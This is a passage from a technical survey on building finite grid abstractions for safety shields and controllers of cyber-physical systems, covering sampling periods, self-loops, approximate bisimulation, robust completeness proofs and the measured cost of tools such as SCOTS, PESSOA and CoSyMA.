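In this example, two cars with the same speed stay the same distance apart, so the successor box does not widen. When trajectories separate, the growth bound multiplies the cell width by e^{Lτ}. With L = 0.5 per second, the box is 1.05 cells wide after 0.1 seconds, 1.6 after 1 second and 12 after 5 seconds.

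### Holding the cell next to an unsafe one

A short calculation shows when a shield can keep a cell that lies beside an unsafe one. Let the cell be [0, η), with the unsafe cell just below it, and suppose some input moves the centre away from the unsafe cell at speed f. After one period the centre is at η/2 + fτ, and the growth bound gives the box a radius of e^{Lτ}η/2. The box stays out of the unsafe cell if its lower end is at least 0, which means

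fτ ≥ (e^{Lτ} − 1)η/2.

For small τ, e^{Lτ} − 1 is close to Lτ, so the period cancels and the condition becomes f ≥ Lη/2. Since (e^{Lτ} − 1)/τ is never less than L, the cell width η has to be below 2f/L whatever the period. If a disturbance can also push the state with speed w, the drift f has to be at least Lη/2 + w.

Lη/2 is the speed, relative to the cell's centre, at which the growth bound allows a state at the cell's edge to approach the unsafe cell. The cell is correctly deleted if neighbouring trajectories separate at the rate L, because that state then moves toward the unsafe cell, but the deletion is spurious if L is an over-estimate. In the scalar example worked by hand, where e^{Lτ} was 1.5 and exact, the outermost winning cell at η = 0.2 met the condition with equality.

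Measurement error changes the picture because it does not shrink with the period. If the sensor may be wrong by up to z, the algorithm adds z once before the move and once after it. The condition becomes

fτ ≥ (e^{Lτ} − 1)(η/2 + z) + 2z.

As τ goes to zero, the left side goes to zero and the right side approaches 2z, so a very short period always fails the condition. Without growth, the minimum period is 2z/f.

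With f = 0.1 metres per second, L = 0.5 per second, cells of 0.2 metres and a perfect sensor, every period up to about 2.5 seconds works. With a sensor error of 1 centimetre, only periods from about 0.55 to 1.78 seconds work. The error also reduces the widest cell for which any period works from just under 0.4 metres to about 0.23 metres, so no period works for cells of 0.25 metres.

Other fixed errors have the same effect. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) uses abstractions with margins that can cover measurement errors and jitter or delays in the control signal. If the margin is the same size at every transition, a shorter period adds it more often, so the drift has to be faster to compensate.

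### Self-loops

When the period is short, most cells are among their own successors. The creeping car's cell [0, 0.2) goes to [0.01, 0.21), which overlaps the original cell, so the adversary can keep the car there indefinitely. In the abstraction, the car's speed can be anything from 0 to 2 metres per second.

In a safety game, the lower end of this range does no harm, because staying in a winning cell forever is a win. But if the task is to reach a target, the adversary can win by keeping the car in one cell forever, although the real car leaves within 2 seconds. Janssens and colleagues call these self-loops stuttering transitions and give them as one of two reasons why short periods fail in such tasks. The other is the chain of lost positions that makes the car too fast.

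Even one stuck variable can make a safety game delete cells it should keep. Suppose the braking car's speed is also divided into cells 2 metres per second wide. At a period of 1 second, braking moves the speed cell [8, 10) exactly onto [6, 8). At 0.9 seconds it moves it to [6.2, 8.2), which overlaps [8, 10). The adversary can then keep the car in its speed cell however long it brakes, while the distance to the wall keeps falling. No starting distance is enough, so the game deletes every cell in which the car travels at 8 to 10 metres per second. The same happens in the slower cells. Full braking for one period has to lower the speed by at least the width of a speed cell, so a shorter period requires narrower speed cells.

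For tasks with a target, several methods remove self-loops after proving that the real system leaves the cell. The algorithm in *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) computes, for each variable, the smallest and largest change over all real moves that stay in the cell. If the smallest change is positive or the largest is negative for at least one variable, the self-loop can be removed. For the creeping car, the change is always 1 centimetre, so the car leaves the cell after at most 20 periods.

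*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same test as Coogan and Arcak and removes the loop if no state can stay in the cell for K steps. Its statistical version simulates trajectories from N random starting states. If every trajectory leaves the cell, then with confidence 1 − γ at least a share γ^{1/N} of all starting states leaves it. For 100 trajectories and 90 per cent confidence, this share is 97.7 per cent. The paper's worked example uses 10, the number of steps, in place of N and gets 79 per cent. The remaining states may stay inside, so this version gives no strict guarantee.

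Removing loops also requires care when a shield allows several actions. One action may drive every state out of the cell to the right and another to the left, but an agent that alternates between them may never leave. Removing a loop does not remove the transition to the next cell, so the car in the abstraction can still move at twenty times its true speed.

### Published rules and experiments

Weber and colleagues' method predicts the number of transitions and uses that prediction to choose a cell's proportions, with the period and the cell's volume fixed. It could not also be used to choose the period. The predicted number of successors per cell falls as τ falls, because e^{Lτ} does, so minimising it would select the shortest available period, where spurious speeds are highest.

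The double pendulum of Weber and colleagues shows how cell size and sampling period interact. The period is 0.01 seconds. On the first grid, the cells for the outer pole's angle are 0.053 radians wide, so the angle in the abstraction can change up to 5.3 radians per second too fast, nearly the highest speed on the grid, 5.7. The optimised grid has cells of the same volume, but they are 0.017 radians wide in this angle and wider in the velocities. This lowers the excess speed to 1.7 radians per second. Weber and colleagues could solve the control problem only on the optimised grid, and they attribute this to its smaller number of spurious transitions. The lower excess speed may be part of the reason.

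A different family of rules applies to incrementally stable systems, in which all trajectories under the same input approach each other. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) relates the period, the grid and a precision ε, the largest allowed distance between the real state and its abstract counterpart. A simplified case in one dimension shows how. Suppose the distance between two trajectories shrinks by the factor e^{−κτ} in one period, and the abstraction then rounds the state to the nearest cell centre, an error of at most η/2. The distance stays within ε if

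e^{−κτ}ε + η/2 ≤ ε, or η ≤ 2(1 − e^{−κτ})ε.

With κ = 1 per second and ε = 0.1 metres, a period of 1 second allows cells up to 0.126 metres wide, and a period of 0.1 seconds allows only 0.019 metres. For short periods, the cell width has to shrink in proportion to the period.

This rule can be met for any period if the cells are small enough. According to *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012), the corresponding general result requires an incremental Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance between two trajectories that decreases steadily. By contrast, according to *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014), its own grid-based construction and some earlier ones may not work for a given period. This can happen when trajectories move apart by a factor C before they converge. Then Ce^{−κτ} has to be below 1, so no grid works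 for a period shorter than ln(C)/κ.

*CoSyMA* (Mouelhi, Girard and Gössler, 2012), a tool for incrementally stable systems, pairs sampling periods of τ, τ/2, τ/4 and so on with correspondingly finer grids. It tries the longest period first and uses shorter ones only where necessary, on the reasoning that a safety controller needs fast switching only near unsafe regions.

Janssens and colleagues measured the effect of the period on tasks with a target. When the task was to swing a pendulum up from its hanging position, none of the periods 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds gave a controller on its own, but an abstraction that offered all five did. For the vehicle in a maze, periods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 seconds failed, and 0.3 seconds gave a guaranteed time of 138.6 seconds. The controller described in the section on growth bounds, which could choose among the four durations, cut this to 97.2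 seconds. A designer who tried only 0.2 and 0.4 seconds would have concluded that the grid was too coarse. Self-loops cause problems in these tasks, however, so the results do not show how strongly a shield would depend on its period.

Long moves help partly because holding an input for 2τ reaches no more cells than two separate moves of τ with the same input, provided the successors are exact. Every real end point of the long move is also an end point of the two short ones, but in the long move the adversary can change the state within its cell only once. In an illustration by Janssens and colleagues, two short moves reach 12 cells, 3 of which touch an obstacle, while a single move of twice the length reaches 4 cells, none of which touch an obstacle.

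### Moves that last until the state has gone far enough

One can limit how far the state moves instead of fixing how long each move lasts. *Lazy Safety Controller Synthesis with Multi-Scale Adaptive-Sampling Abstractions of Nonlinear Systems* (Ivanova and Girard, IFAC World Congress 2020) describes an algorithm that does this. For each cell and input, it follows an over-estimate of the reachable set and ends the move just before that set leaves a box around the cell's centre. The box has half-width (j + ½)η, where η is the cell width and j is a positive integer, so each move has at most 2j + 1 successors along each axis. A separate time limit ends moves that would never leave the box.

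With j = 1, the creeping car's move lasts just under 2 seconds. The adversary can advance one cell in that time, so the abstract speed is almost exactly right. On the same grid, a car at 1 metre per second gets a move of just under 0.2 seconds. If trajectories separate quickly, the box widens to the limit sooner, so the move is shorter.

The algorithm has several values of j available for each input and uses a smaller one only where the larger ones cannot guarantee safety, so the resulting controller leaves out some safe actions. A shield meant to give a learning agent as much choice as possible would have to include those actions too.

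Ivanova and Girard tested the method on two heated rooms, whose temperatures had to stay between 19 and 23 degrees while the outside temperature varied between −10 and 10. At most one heater could be on at a time. With cells 1 degree wide, the controller covered 89 per cent of the safe set. It covered 98 per cent both with 25 cells per axis and with a grid that mixed several cell sizes. They did not compare the method with a fixed period, so the experiment does not show how much the variable durations contributed to the coverage on the coarse grid.

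### Safety between the samples

Like the safety game defined in the first section, *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* considers safety only at the sampling instants.

With a long period, the game can keep states that hit an obstacle between samples, as the oscillator shows. If the period is a full turn, 2π, every state returns to its starting point, so with exact successors each cell's only successor is itself. If a small disc-shaped obstacle is centered at (−1.5, 0), the game deletes only the cells that touch the disc. It keeps the cell containing the state (1.5, 0), even though that state reaches the center of the obstacle half a period later.

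Shrinking the safe set by Mτ/2, as in the previous section, restores the guarantee for a system that never moves faster than M, but the margin grows with the period. The alternative is to check the whole move, as Ivanova and Girard do by allowing a move only if the over-estimated reachable set avoids the unsafe states throughout. *Symbolic Self-triggered Control of Continuous-time Non-deterministic Systems without Stability Assumptions* (2020), in which inputs also have different lengths, likewise requires every trajectory from the cell to stay in the allowed set for the full length of the input. This check needs the reachable set at all times, so Ivanova and Girard recommend simple boxes, which are faster to compute but less accurate.

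Janssens and colleagues' transitions depend only on where a move ends, so their correctness theorem would not rule out a vehicle driving through a thin wall during the move, even if successors were over-estimated. With their longest duration, 1.9 seconds, a vehicle driving straight at top speed covers 1.9 units of a maze about 10 units wide.

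## Proofs that finer grids recover the winning region

Refining the grid recovered nearly all of the true winning region in the scalar example and none of it for the uncontrolled oscillator. A proof that refinement works must therefore assume a property that the oscillator lacks. One family of proofs covers systems whose trajectories converge. The other also covers systems whose trajectories separate, but recovers only states that would still be winning if a small disturbance acted at every step.

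### Trajectories that converge

A system is incrementally stable if any two trajectories under the same inputs are at most β(d, t) apart at time t, where d is their initial distance. β grows with d and falls to zero as t grows, and the same β has to work for all starting states and input sequences. Two identical rooms with the same heating and weather are an example, because their temperatures approach each other. Neither of the systems worked by hand is incrementally stable, because the distance between two trajectories grows by half every period in the scalar example and stays constant in the oscillator.

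For such systems, the method in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* simulates one trajectory from each grid point for one period and adds transitions to the grid points near its end, instead of over-estimating successor sets. Mouelhi and colleagues keep only the transition to the nearest grid point, so each action has a single successor and the adversary has no choice. This model omits many moves that real states can make, so the soundness proof from the first section does not apply to it.

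A different argument takes its place. Let V(x, y) be an incremental Lyapunov function, which measures how far apart two states are. Suppose that V(x, y) is at least |x − y| and at most M|x − y|, that moving y by a distance s changes V by at most Gs, and that V shrinks by the factor e^{−κτ} in each period. Let r be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. By the same reasoning as in the one-dimensional rule in the section on sampling periods, a real state and a grid point that start with V at most ε keep it at most ε if

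r ≤ (1 − e^{−κτ})ε/G.

The grid also needs r ≤ ε/M, so that every real state has a partner to start with.

Every real move has a matching grid move under the same action that ends within ε of it, and every grid move likewise has a matching real move. A relation with this property is an ε-approximate bisimulation. It limits spurious transitions because a chain of grid moves of any length stays within ε of a real trajectory. The drift that carried the oscillator into its obstacle cannot build up here, since the system shrinks old rounding errors faster than the grid adds new ones.

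*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) proves that every incrementally stable control system has an approximately bisimilar symbolic model for any chosen precision, and that the model is finite if the state space is bounded. Controllers designed from these models do not carry over robustly to systems with disturbances. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) extends the construction to these systems.

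Some switched systems are incrementally stable only if the controller holds each mode for a minimum time T. Each mode then has its own V, and changing from one V to another can raise the value by a factor of up to m. The proof requires T > ln(m)/κ, and the limit on r from the rounding step shrinks by the factor

(1/m − e^{−κT})/(1 − e^{−κT}).

With κ = 1, m = 2 and T = 1, this factor is 0.21, so the grid has to be almost five times finer. The model also has to record the current mode and the time since the last switch, which multiplies the number of abstract states.

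### A shield with a lower and an upper bound

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) turned this relation into a shield. The method shrinks the safe set by ε on every side and solves the safety game on the grid points. In a real state x, the shield allows every action that the game allows at any grid point paired with x. The real state stays within ε of a winning grid point, and that point is at least ε inside the safe set, so the real state is safe.

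The shield allows at least the actions that the most permissive shield for the safe set shrunk by 2ε would allow. The proof uses the match in the other direction. A safe strategy for the real system on the set shrunk by 2ε gives a safe strategy on the grid points for the set shrunk by ε, and the solution of the game includes every such strategy.

A designer can also compute an upper bound by solving the game again with the safe set enlarged by ε. The resulting map allows at least every action the ideal shield allows. The ideal shield lies between the two maps, so comparing them shows how many harmless actions the first map might be blocking.

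Girard tested this on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another by flipping a switch. The state consists of a current and a scaled voltage, and the safe set is 0.5 wide in both. With ε = 0.05 and a period of 1, the shrunken set contained 169,744 grid points, or 412 along each axis. The points are about 0.001 apart, a spacing about fifty times finer than the precision ε. Computing the upper bound required 383,161 points.

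The converter needs such a fine grid because its trajectories converge slowly, with κ = 0.014. The earlier experiment in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* used a period of 0.5 and required r to be at most ε/145. Grid points 0.025 apart then gave a precision ε of 2.6, which is larger than the set the state had to stay in, 0.4 by 0.1. The paper calls that model useless in practice and includes it as an illustration.

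All these guarantees apply at the sampling instants. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models* (Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi, 2016) compares whole trajectory segments instead of end points, so its precision ε also holds between samples.

As ε shrinks, the shield approaches the ideal one only if the problem is, in Girard's words, "somehow robust", meaning that shrinking the safe set slightly changes the ideal shield only slightly. Even very stable systems can fail this condition. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x with no inputs and the safe set is [0, 1), every state stays safe forever while approaching 0. But if the safe set is shrunk by any margin, every trajectory eventually leaves it at the lower end, so no state is winning for any ε > 0.

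In this example, an ordinary grid with a cell edge at 0 keeps every cell, since [0, η) maps into itself. This again depends on how the grid happens to be aligned. If a cell straddles 0, solving the game deletes that cell, then its neighbour, and eventually all of them.

### Trajectories that separate

Cars, pendulums and the scalar example are not incrementally stable. As *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) notes, earlier work that did not assume incremental stability obtained only a one-sided relation. A controller found on the grid then works on the real system, but a failed search does not show that no controller exists.

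Robust completeness narrows this gap. An algorithm is robustly complete if it finds a controller whenever one exists that withstands a disturbance of some size δ > 0. The proof is short for safety games.

Let F(x, a) be the next state without disturbance. Let the robust winning region W_δ be the largest set of safe states such that, from every x in the set, some action a keeps F(x, a) + d in the set for every disturbance d of at most δ in each variable. Suppose that one period multiplies distances between states by at most Λ. For a growth bound in one dimension, Λ = e^{Lτ}.

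Now take a cell, any state x in it and an action a. SCOTS draws a box around F(c, a), where c is the cell's centre. Each point of the box is within Λη/2 of F(c, a), which is itself within Λη/2 of F(x, a). The adversary may continue from any state in a cell that touches the box, which adds at most η. Every state from which the adversary can continue is therefore within

(Λ + 1)η

of the place where x really went. If this is at most δ, the adversary on the grid has no move that a push of size δ could not produce.

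Consider all cells that lie wholly inside W_δ. For each of them, pick a state x and an action that keeps x in W_δ under all pushes up to δ. The successor cells contain only states within δ of F(x, a), so they also lie wholly inside W_δ. The deletion rule never removes a cell from such a collection. This gives

cells inside W_δ ⊆ winning region on the grid ⊆ true winning region,

where the second inclusion is the soundness result from the first section.

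As η shrinks, the condition holds for smaller and smaller δ, so the grid eventually keeps every state that wins with some margin, except possibly states on the edge of the safe set. A state whose cell extends outside W_δ can still be recovered, because its safe neighbours win with a slightly smaller δ.

Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proved this for a much wider class of tasks, which includes reaching a target and patrolling. His condition is

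δ₁ + Λ(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂.

Here μ is the spacing of the input grid and ε is the amount by which the computed successor set may exceed the true one. The finite abstraction then lies between the system with disturbance δ₁ and the system with the larger disturbance δ₂. A controller for the abstraction works under disturbance δ₁, and if the abstraction has no controller, no controller works under δ₂. Liu also requires a margin in the labels, so a cell counts as safe only if all states within a small distance of it are safe.

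The second half of the proof starts from a controller for the real system, which may use any input, and replaces each input with a nearby one on the input grid. A feedback refinement relation does not permit this substitution. Liu's relation allows the real input to differ from the abstract one, but still requires a single input to work for the whole cell.

*Robustly Complete Synthesis of Memoryless Controllers for Nonlinear Systems with Reach-and-Stay Specifications* (Li and Liu, 2018) computes the winning region as a union of boxes instead of using a fixed abstraction. Its algorithm splits a box only if it cannot decide whether the box belongs to the region. The result contains the whole robust winning region if Λh ≤ δ, where h is the smallest width to which the algorithm may split a box. This condition has no extra η term because the algorithm compares each image directly with the current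 winning set, without rounding the image outwards to cells.

The limit h also makes the algorithm stop. Li and Liu give an example in which each step squares the distance r from the origin, and the task is to reach a region around the origin and stay there. The winning set is the open disc r < 1. An exact computation produces a closed set after every round, so it never arrives at the open disc. Li and Liu's tool for this kind of synthesis is ROCS.

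In *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, Meng and Liu (2023) note that for systems with random noise, the number of unnecessary transitions is hard to quantify and completeness had been an open question. They construct finite abstractions that are both sound and approximately complete by measuring distances between probability distributions instead of states.

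### The scalar example with a disturbance

In the scalar example with a push d of at most δ, the rule becomes x⁺ = 1.5x + u + d. At the edge x = 1 − 2δ, the best input is −0.5, and the worst push gives

1.5(1 − 2δ) − 0.5 + δ = 1 − 2δ,

so the state just stays in the region. The robust winning region is the interval from −(1 − 2δ) to 1 − 2δ. This holds for δ up to 0.25. With larger pushes, the three inputs no longer cover all states near the middle.

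The grid loses less than one cell width on each side of the undisturbed region, so cells of width η ≤ 2δ are enough to recover the robust region. For δ = 0.1, cells can be up to 0.2 wide.

### Slack that does not shrink

Over-estimating the successor set does not break the proof if the excess is proportional to η. For the oscillator, the growth bound gives oversized boxes, but these only increase Λ, and a finer grid compensates for that. The proof fails if part of the excess has the same size s on every grid, because the condition becomes (Λ + 1)η + s ≤ δ, which no grid satisfies when δ < s.

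In the scalar example, suppose a tool widens every successor interval by s at both ends. The outermost cell can stay in the winning region only if 1.5Kη − 0.5 + s ≤ Kη, which simplifies to Kη ≤ 1 − 2s. With s = 0.1, the winning region never extends beyond 0.8, however small the cells are. The error in the tool's bounds has the same effect as a real disturbance of 0.1.

The growth bound for the disturbed oscillator has this problem, and so does the constant term in a growth bound fitted to data. A decomposition function can also have it if it is loose in the disturbance as well as in the state.

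Liu avoids the problem by covering each cell with smaller boxes, as in the section on growth bounds, until the excess falls below any chosen ε. This works only if the bound on each box tightens as the box shrinks.

A fixed input grid also causes a loss that refining the state grid cannot remove. Suppose the machine in the scalar example could apply any input from −0.5 to 0.5, but the abstraction considers only −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Then the region ends where 1.5x − 0.3 = x, at 0.6 instead of 1.

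Sensor error does not shrink with η either, but part of the loss it causes is real, because a controller with a poor sensor can do less. Liu covers an error of up to e per variable by solving the problem for a disturbance of at least (Λ + 1)e and shrinking the safe set by e.

### Systems without a margin

Any steady inward push, however small, eventually takes the uncontrolled oscillator into the disc, so W_δ is empty for every δ > 0. The chain of inclusions then implies only that the grid's winning region is contained in the ring.

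Liu's procedure would correctly report, for any δ₂, that no controller withstands δ₂, but a designer might wrongly conclude that the oscillator is unsafe. Li and Liu warn that their theorem does not imply convergence to the true winning region, because the robust regions need not approach it as δ goes to zero.

This changes if the controller can shift the state by up to 0.1 per period in any direction. It can then cancel any push of length up to 0.1, so the whole ring between the disc and the circle of radius 2 is robustly winning, provided the ring is at least 0.2 wide. Rotation preserves distances, so with exact successors the adversary gains at most two cell diagonals per period, or 2.83η. A cell width of η = 0.035 keeps this below 0.1, so every cell wholly inside the ring is winning. The square [−2, 2]² then has about 13,000 cells.

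The bouncing ball in Brorholt and colleagues' work falls outside both families for a different reason. Two balls that start in nearly the same state may end the period with one still falling and the other already rising after a bounce. Their velocities then differ by nearly twice the impact speed, however close they started, so no Λ exists. The proofs therefore do not explain why Uppaal Coshy finds a good shield for the ball on a fine grid. Their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for refinement to work.

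### How fine the proofs require the grid to be

In the stable case, the shield's safety depends on the inequality, so a designer has to satisfy it even if a coarser grid seems to work. In the general case, the shield is safe on any grid, and the inequality only determines what a designer can conclude when the game has no solution, or which grids are fine enough to guarantee a solution in advance.

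The general proofs often require a much finer grid than necessary. In the scalar example, Λ is 1.5, so the condition (Λ + 1)η ≤ δ gives η ≤ 0.4δ, while the direct calculation gave 2δ. The condition therefore makes the cells five times narrower than necessary, and the same factor in three dimensions would mean 125 times as many cells. Li and Liu's condition gives 0.67δ, which is three times narrower than necessary. The proofs assume that the adversary gains the full distance in the worst direction at every step, but in the scalar example the push holds the outermost cell in place, so the adversary gains nothing there.

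Liu's own experiment shows a similar gap. A vehicle has to drive around walls to a target, with a period of 0.3. The first grid has η = 0.2 and μ = 0.3, and the abstraction yields a controller. Two cars with the same heading and the same inputs stay the same distance apart, so Λ is at least 1, and the condition holds only for

δ₂ ≥ 1 × (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.2 = 0.7.

But the car starts in a corridor only 1.2 wide, and a push of 0.7 to either side can drive it into a wall or off the map in the first period. No controller can withstand that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a solution on this grid, although the game had one.

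For a controller that withstands a disturbance of 0.05, Liu used η = 0.05, which gave 782,691 cells. The computation took about 77 minutes, including solving the game. In a simulation with a disturbance of 0.15, the vehicle violated the specification. This does not rule out another controller that withstands 0.15.

Liu notes that a finer abstraction could settle such questions for any two values δ₁ < δ₂. For δ₁ = 0.05 and δ₂ = 0.1, the condition requires 2η + μ ≤ 0.05 even with Λ = 1 and exact successors. Choosing η = μ = 1/60, for example, gives about 21 million cells and 14,641 inputs, so the tool has to compute successors for about 3 × 10¹¹ combinations. Liu says that complexity is not a concern of the paper.

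The sampling period affects the required width too. If a system withstands a steady push of speed w, it can tolerate a displacement of roughly wτ per period, so the condition becomes

η ≤ wτ/(e^{Lτ} + 1).

The right-hand side is largest at a period of about 1.28/L, which allows a cell width of 0.28w/L. With w = 0.1 metres per second and L = 0.5 per second, the period is about 2.6 seconds and the cells can be 5.6 centimetres wide.

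Li and Liu say that the small grid sizes in Liu's theorem can easily make the computation intractable. Their algorithm still has to allow boxes as narrow as δ/Λ, but it uses them only where wider boxes are inconclusive.

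## Measured cost: cells, transitions, time and memory

The proof for Liu's vehicle required a fine grid. Whether a grid that fine is practical depends on how many cells and transitions it has, which a short calculation gives. Published run times show how many the tools can handle.

### Counting cells and transitions

If the domain is Dᵢ wide in the i-th variable, the grid has

N = (D₁/η₁)(D₂/η₂)⋯(Dₙ/ηₙ)

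cells. Halving every width multiplies N by 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six. The number of transitions is N times the number of inputs times the average number of successors.

To estimate the successors, suppose that distances grow by the factor e^{Lτ} in each variable during one period, and that a disturbance can shift each variable by up to W by the end of it. The growth bound then gives a box of width e^{Lτ}η + 2W, and by the averaging formula used for the oscillator, a cell has about

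(e^{Lτ} + 1 + 2W/η)ⁿ

successors per input.

As with the oscillator, refinement leaves the number of successors per cell unchanged without a disturbance and raises it with one. With three variables, e^{Lτ} = 1.5 and W = 0.05, a cell has 27 successors at η = 0.2, 43 at η = 0.1 and 91 at η = 0.05. Without the disturbance it has 16 at every width. The two halvings of η multiply the total number of transitions by 12.7 and 17, compared with 8 each without the disturbance. For very small cells the factor approaches 64, so the transitions grow with the square of the number of cells. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) gives this quadratic rate for abstractions in general.

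The table shows the computing resources needed for a grid with 100 cells per axis, ten inputs, e^{Lτ} = 1.5 and no disturbance. Memory is calculated using 8 bytes for each cell index and 2 bytes per cell for the finished shield, which stores one bit per input for each cell.

| State variables | Cells | Transitions | Memory for all transitions | Memory for two corners per box | Memory for the finished shield |
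|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 6 × 10⁵ | 5 MB | 1.6 MB | 20 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.3 GB | 160 MB | 2 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 310 GB | 16 GB | 200 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 20 PB | 160 TB | 2 TB |

Since the successors form a box, a tool can store only two opposite corner cells and list the rest when it needs them. This cuts storage by a factor of 3 with two variables and 122 with six, but the six-variable grid is still infeasible.

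### The vehicle benchmark

Rungger and Zamani timed SCOTS on the vehicle-in-a-maze example that Reissig and colleagues also used. With cells of width 0.2, the grid has 51 × 51 × 35 = 91,035 cells, and there are 49 inputs. The vehicle must reach a target without touching the walls, so the game differs from a shield's, but the abstraction is built the same way.

| Tool | Processor | Transitions | Abstraction (s) | Game (s) |
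|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESSOA | Core 2 Duo, 2.4 GHz | 34,020,088 | 13,509 | 535 |
| SCOTS, obstacles handled in the game | i7, 3.5 GHz | 37,316,812 | 100 | 413 |
| SCOTS, obstacles as overflow cells | i7, 3.5 GHz | 18,991,758 | 53 | 210 |
| Munich tool | i7, 2.9 GHz | 28,398,299 | 2.33 | 0.22 |

The Munich tool is an in-house program of the University of the Federal Armed Forces. PESSOA's figures come from *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010), which identifies the size of the abstractions as the method's current limitation.

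The first SCOTS run has about 8.4 successors per cell and input. The formula gives 8 for a parked car, whose cell does not widen, and 10.5 at top speed and full steering. Inputs that would take the car off the grid have no transitions, which lowers the average.

Turning the obstacles into overflow cells removes 49 per cent of the transitions and cuts both run times by almost the same percentage. Within one tool, run time is roughly proportional to the number of transitions.

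Build time does not track transition count across tools. The transition counts of PESSOA, the Munich tool and the first SCOTS run lie within a third of each other, but PESSOA took 5,800 times as long as the Munich tool to build the abstraction. Differences between processors account for little of this gap. PESSOA ran partly in Matlab, which Rungger and Zamani blame for its slow abstraction. They attribute the gap between SCOTS and the Munich tool mainly to the data structure in which SCOTS stores its transitions. A 5,800-fold speed-up offsets only four halvings of the cell width with three variables, and only two with six.

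The Munich tool also solves the game differently, using an algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path method, while SCOTS and PESSOA go through the transitions again in every round. In the counterpart for safety games, whenever the solver deletes a cell, it looks up the cells that lead there, removes the actions responsible, and deletes any cell that has no action left. It reads each transition once, however many rounds the deletions would otherwise take, but it needs a second copy of the transitions sorted by successor.

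Rungger and Zamani's other benchmark, the DC-DC converter, is a true safety task with two state variables. Here SCOTS and PESSOA ran on the same 3.5 GHz processor, and all the code was in C.

| Tool | Abstraction (s) | Game (s) |
|---|---|---|
| PESSOA, one successor per action | 478.7 | 65.2 |
| PESSOA, over-estimated successor sets | 934.4 | 91.1 |
| SCOTS | 18.1 | 75.4 |
| CoSyMA | not reported | 8.32 |

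SCOTS built its abstraction 26 to 52 times faster than PESSOA. This surprised Rungger and Zamani because Matlab could not explain the difference this time. CoSyMA's figure comes from its own paper, and the comparison doesn't list the processor used, so its nine-fold advantage over SCOTS in solving the game is only approximate.

### Storing the transitions

SCOTS, PESSOA and CoSyMA can all store transitions in a binary decision diagram, which encodes the numbers of the cell, the input and the successor in binary and represents the transitions as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the digits. Identical parts of the graph share a single copy, so a regular pattern takes little memory, but adding or looking up a transition takes longer because it means working through the graph. CoSyMA therefore also supports hash tables, which store transitions individually and find them quickly but don't use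 less memory when the pattern is regular. According to Majumdar and colleagues, version 2 of SCOTS has moved away from decision diagrams because of their run time.

Majumdar and colleagues measured how much memory the plain transitions take up for a series of car models. The models add heading, speed and turn rate to the position, one variable at a time.

| State variables | Cell–input pairs | Memory for transitions | Memory per pair |
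|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810,000 | 78 MB | 96 bytes |
| 3 | 451,584 | 135 MB | 299 bytes |
| 4 | 4,967,424 | 5.6 GB | 1.1 kB |
| 5 | 30,735,936 | 364 GB | 12 kB |

The five-variable grid is coarse, with about 630,000 cells, or 14 per axis, but its transitions still did not fit into the machine's 100 GB of memory. Most of the increase in memory from four to five variables comes from the memory per pair, which grows tenfold, while the number of pairs grows sixfold.

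Their remedy is a neural network that takes a cell and an input and returns the centre and size of the successor box. They train it on every transition, reading the data from disk in blocks. Then they measure its largest error over all cell-input pairs and widen every box by that amount, so no transition is lost. The networks take up 488 kB for every model. For the five-variable car, computing the networks took about 50 hours, and solving the game took another five.

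This saves only working memory, since a program still has to compute all 364 GB of transitions and write them to disk before training starts. The correction also widens each box by about 0.02 on every side, a tenth of a cell. If a network of the same size is no more accurate on a finer grid, this margin stays fixed, like the slack in the previous section, and limits what refinement can recover.

### Computing transitions on demand

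A solver can also recompute each successor box when needed instead of storing transitions. Memory use then falls to one bit per cell for the winning region, plus the shield at the end. With six variables and 100 cells per axis, the winning region takes 125 GB, which fits in a large server's memory.

Time becomes the obstacle. The Munich tool spent roughly half a microsecond on each cell–input pair of the vehicle, and at that speed a single round of the game on the six-variable grid in the first table would take about two months. The method also needs a formula for the box that is quick to evaluate, such as a growth bound. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method does not apply to abstractions learned from sampled trajectories when no compact formula for the bound is available.

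On-demand computation helps most when large parts of the grid never need fine resolution. Mallik (2022), in *Pushing the Barriers in Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines coarse and fine grid layers, and the tool Mascot computes transitions in the fine layers only where it needs them. Mascot was up to ten times faster on standard benchmarks for safety and for reaching a target.

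### More processors

The successors of each cell can be computed independently, so many processors can share the work. Alimghuzin, Mari and colleagues (2012), in *A Map-Reduce Parallel Approach to Automatic Synthesis of Control Software*, split the synthesis for an inverted pendulum among 60 processors and finished in about 16 hours instead of 25 days. That is 37 times faster, or 62 per cent of the ideal 60-fold speed-up. Even the ideal speed-up would only roughly offset the extra work of halving the cell width three times with two variables, twice with three variables or once with six.

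*pFaces* (Khaled and Zamani, 2019) presents a framework that runs symbolic control algorithms on parallel hardware, including graphics processors, and reports speed-ups of up to 30,000 times over serial programs. *AMYTISS* (2020) does the same for systems with random noise and can use cloud servers. Neither framework changes how the number of cells depends on the number of variables.

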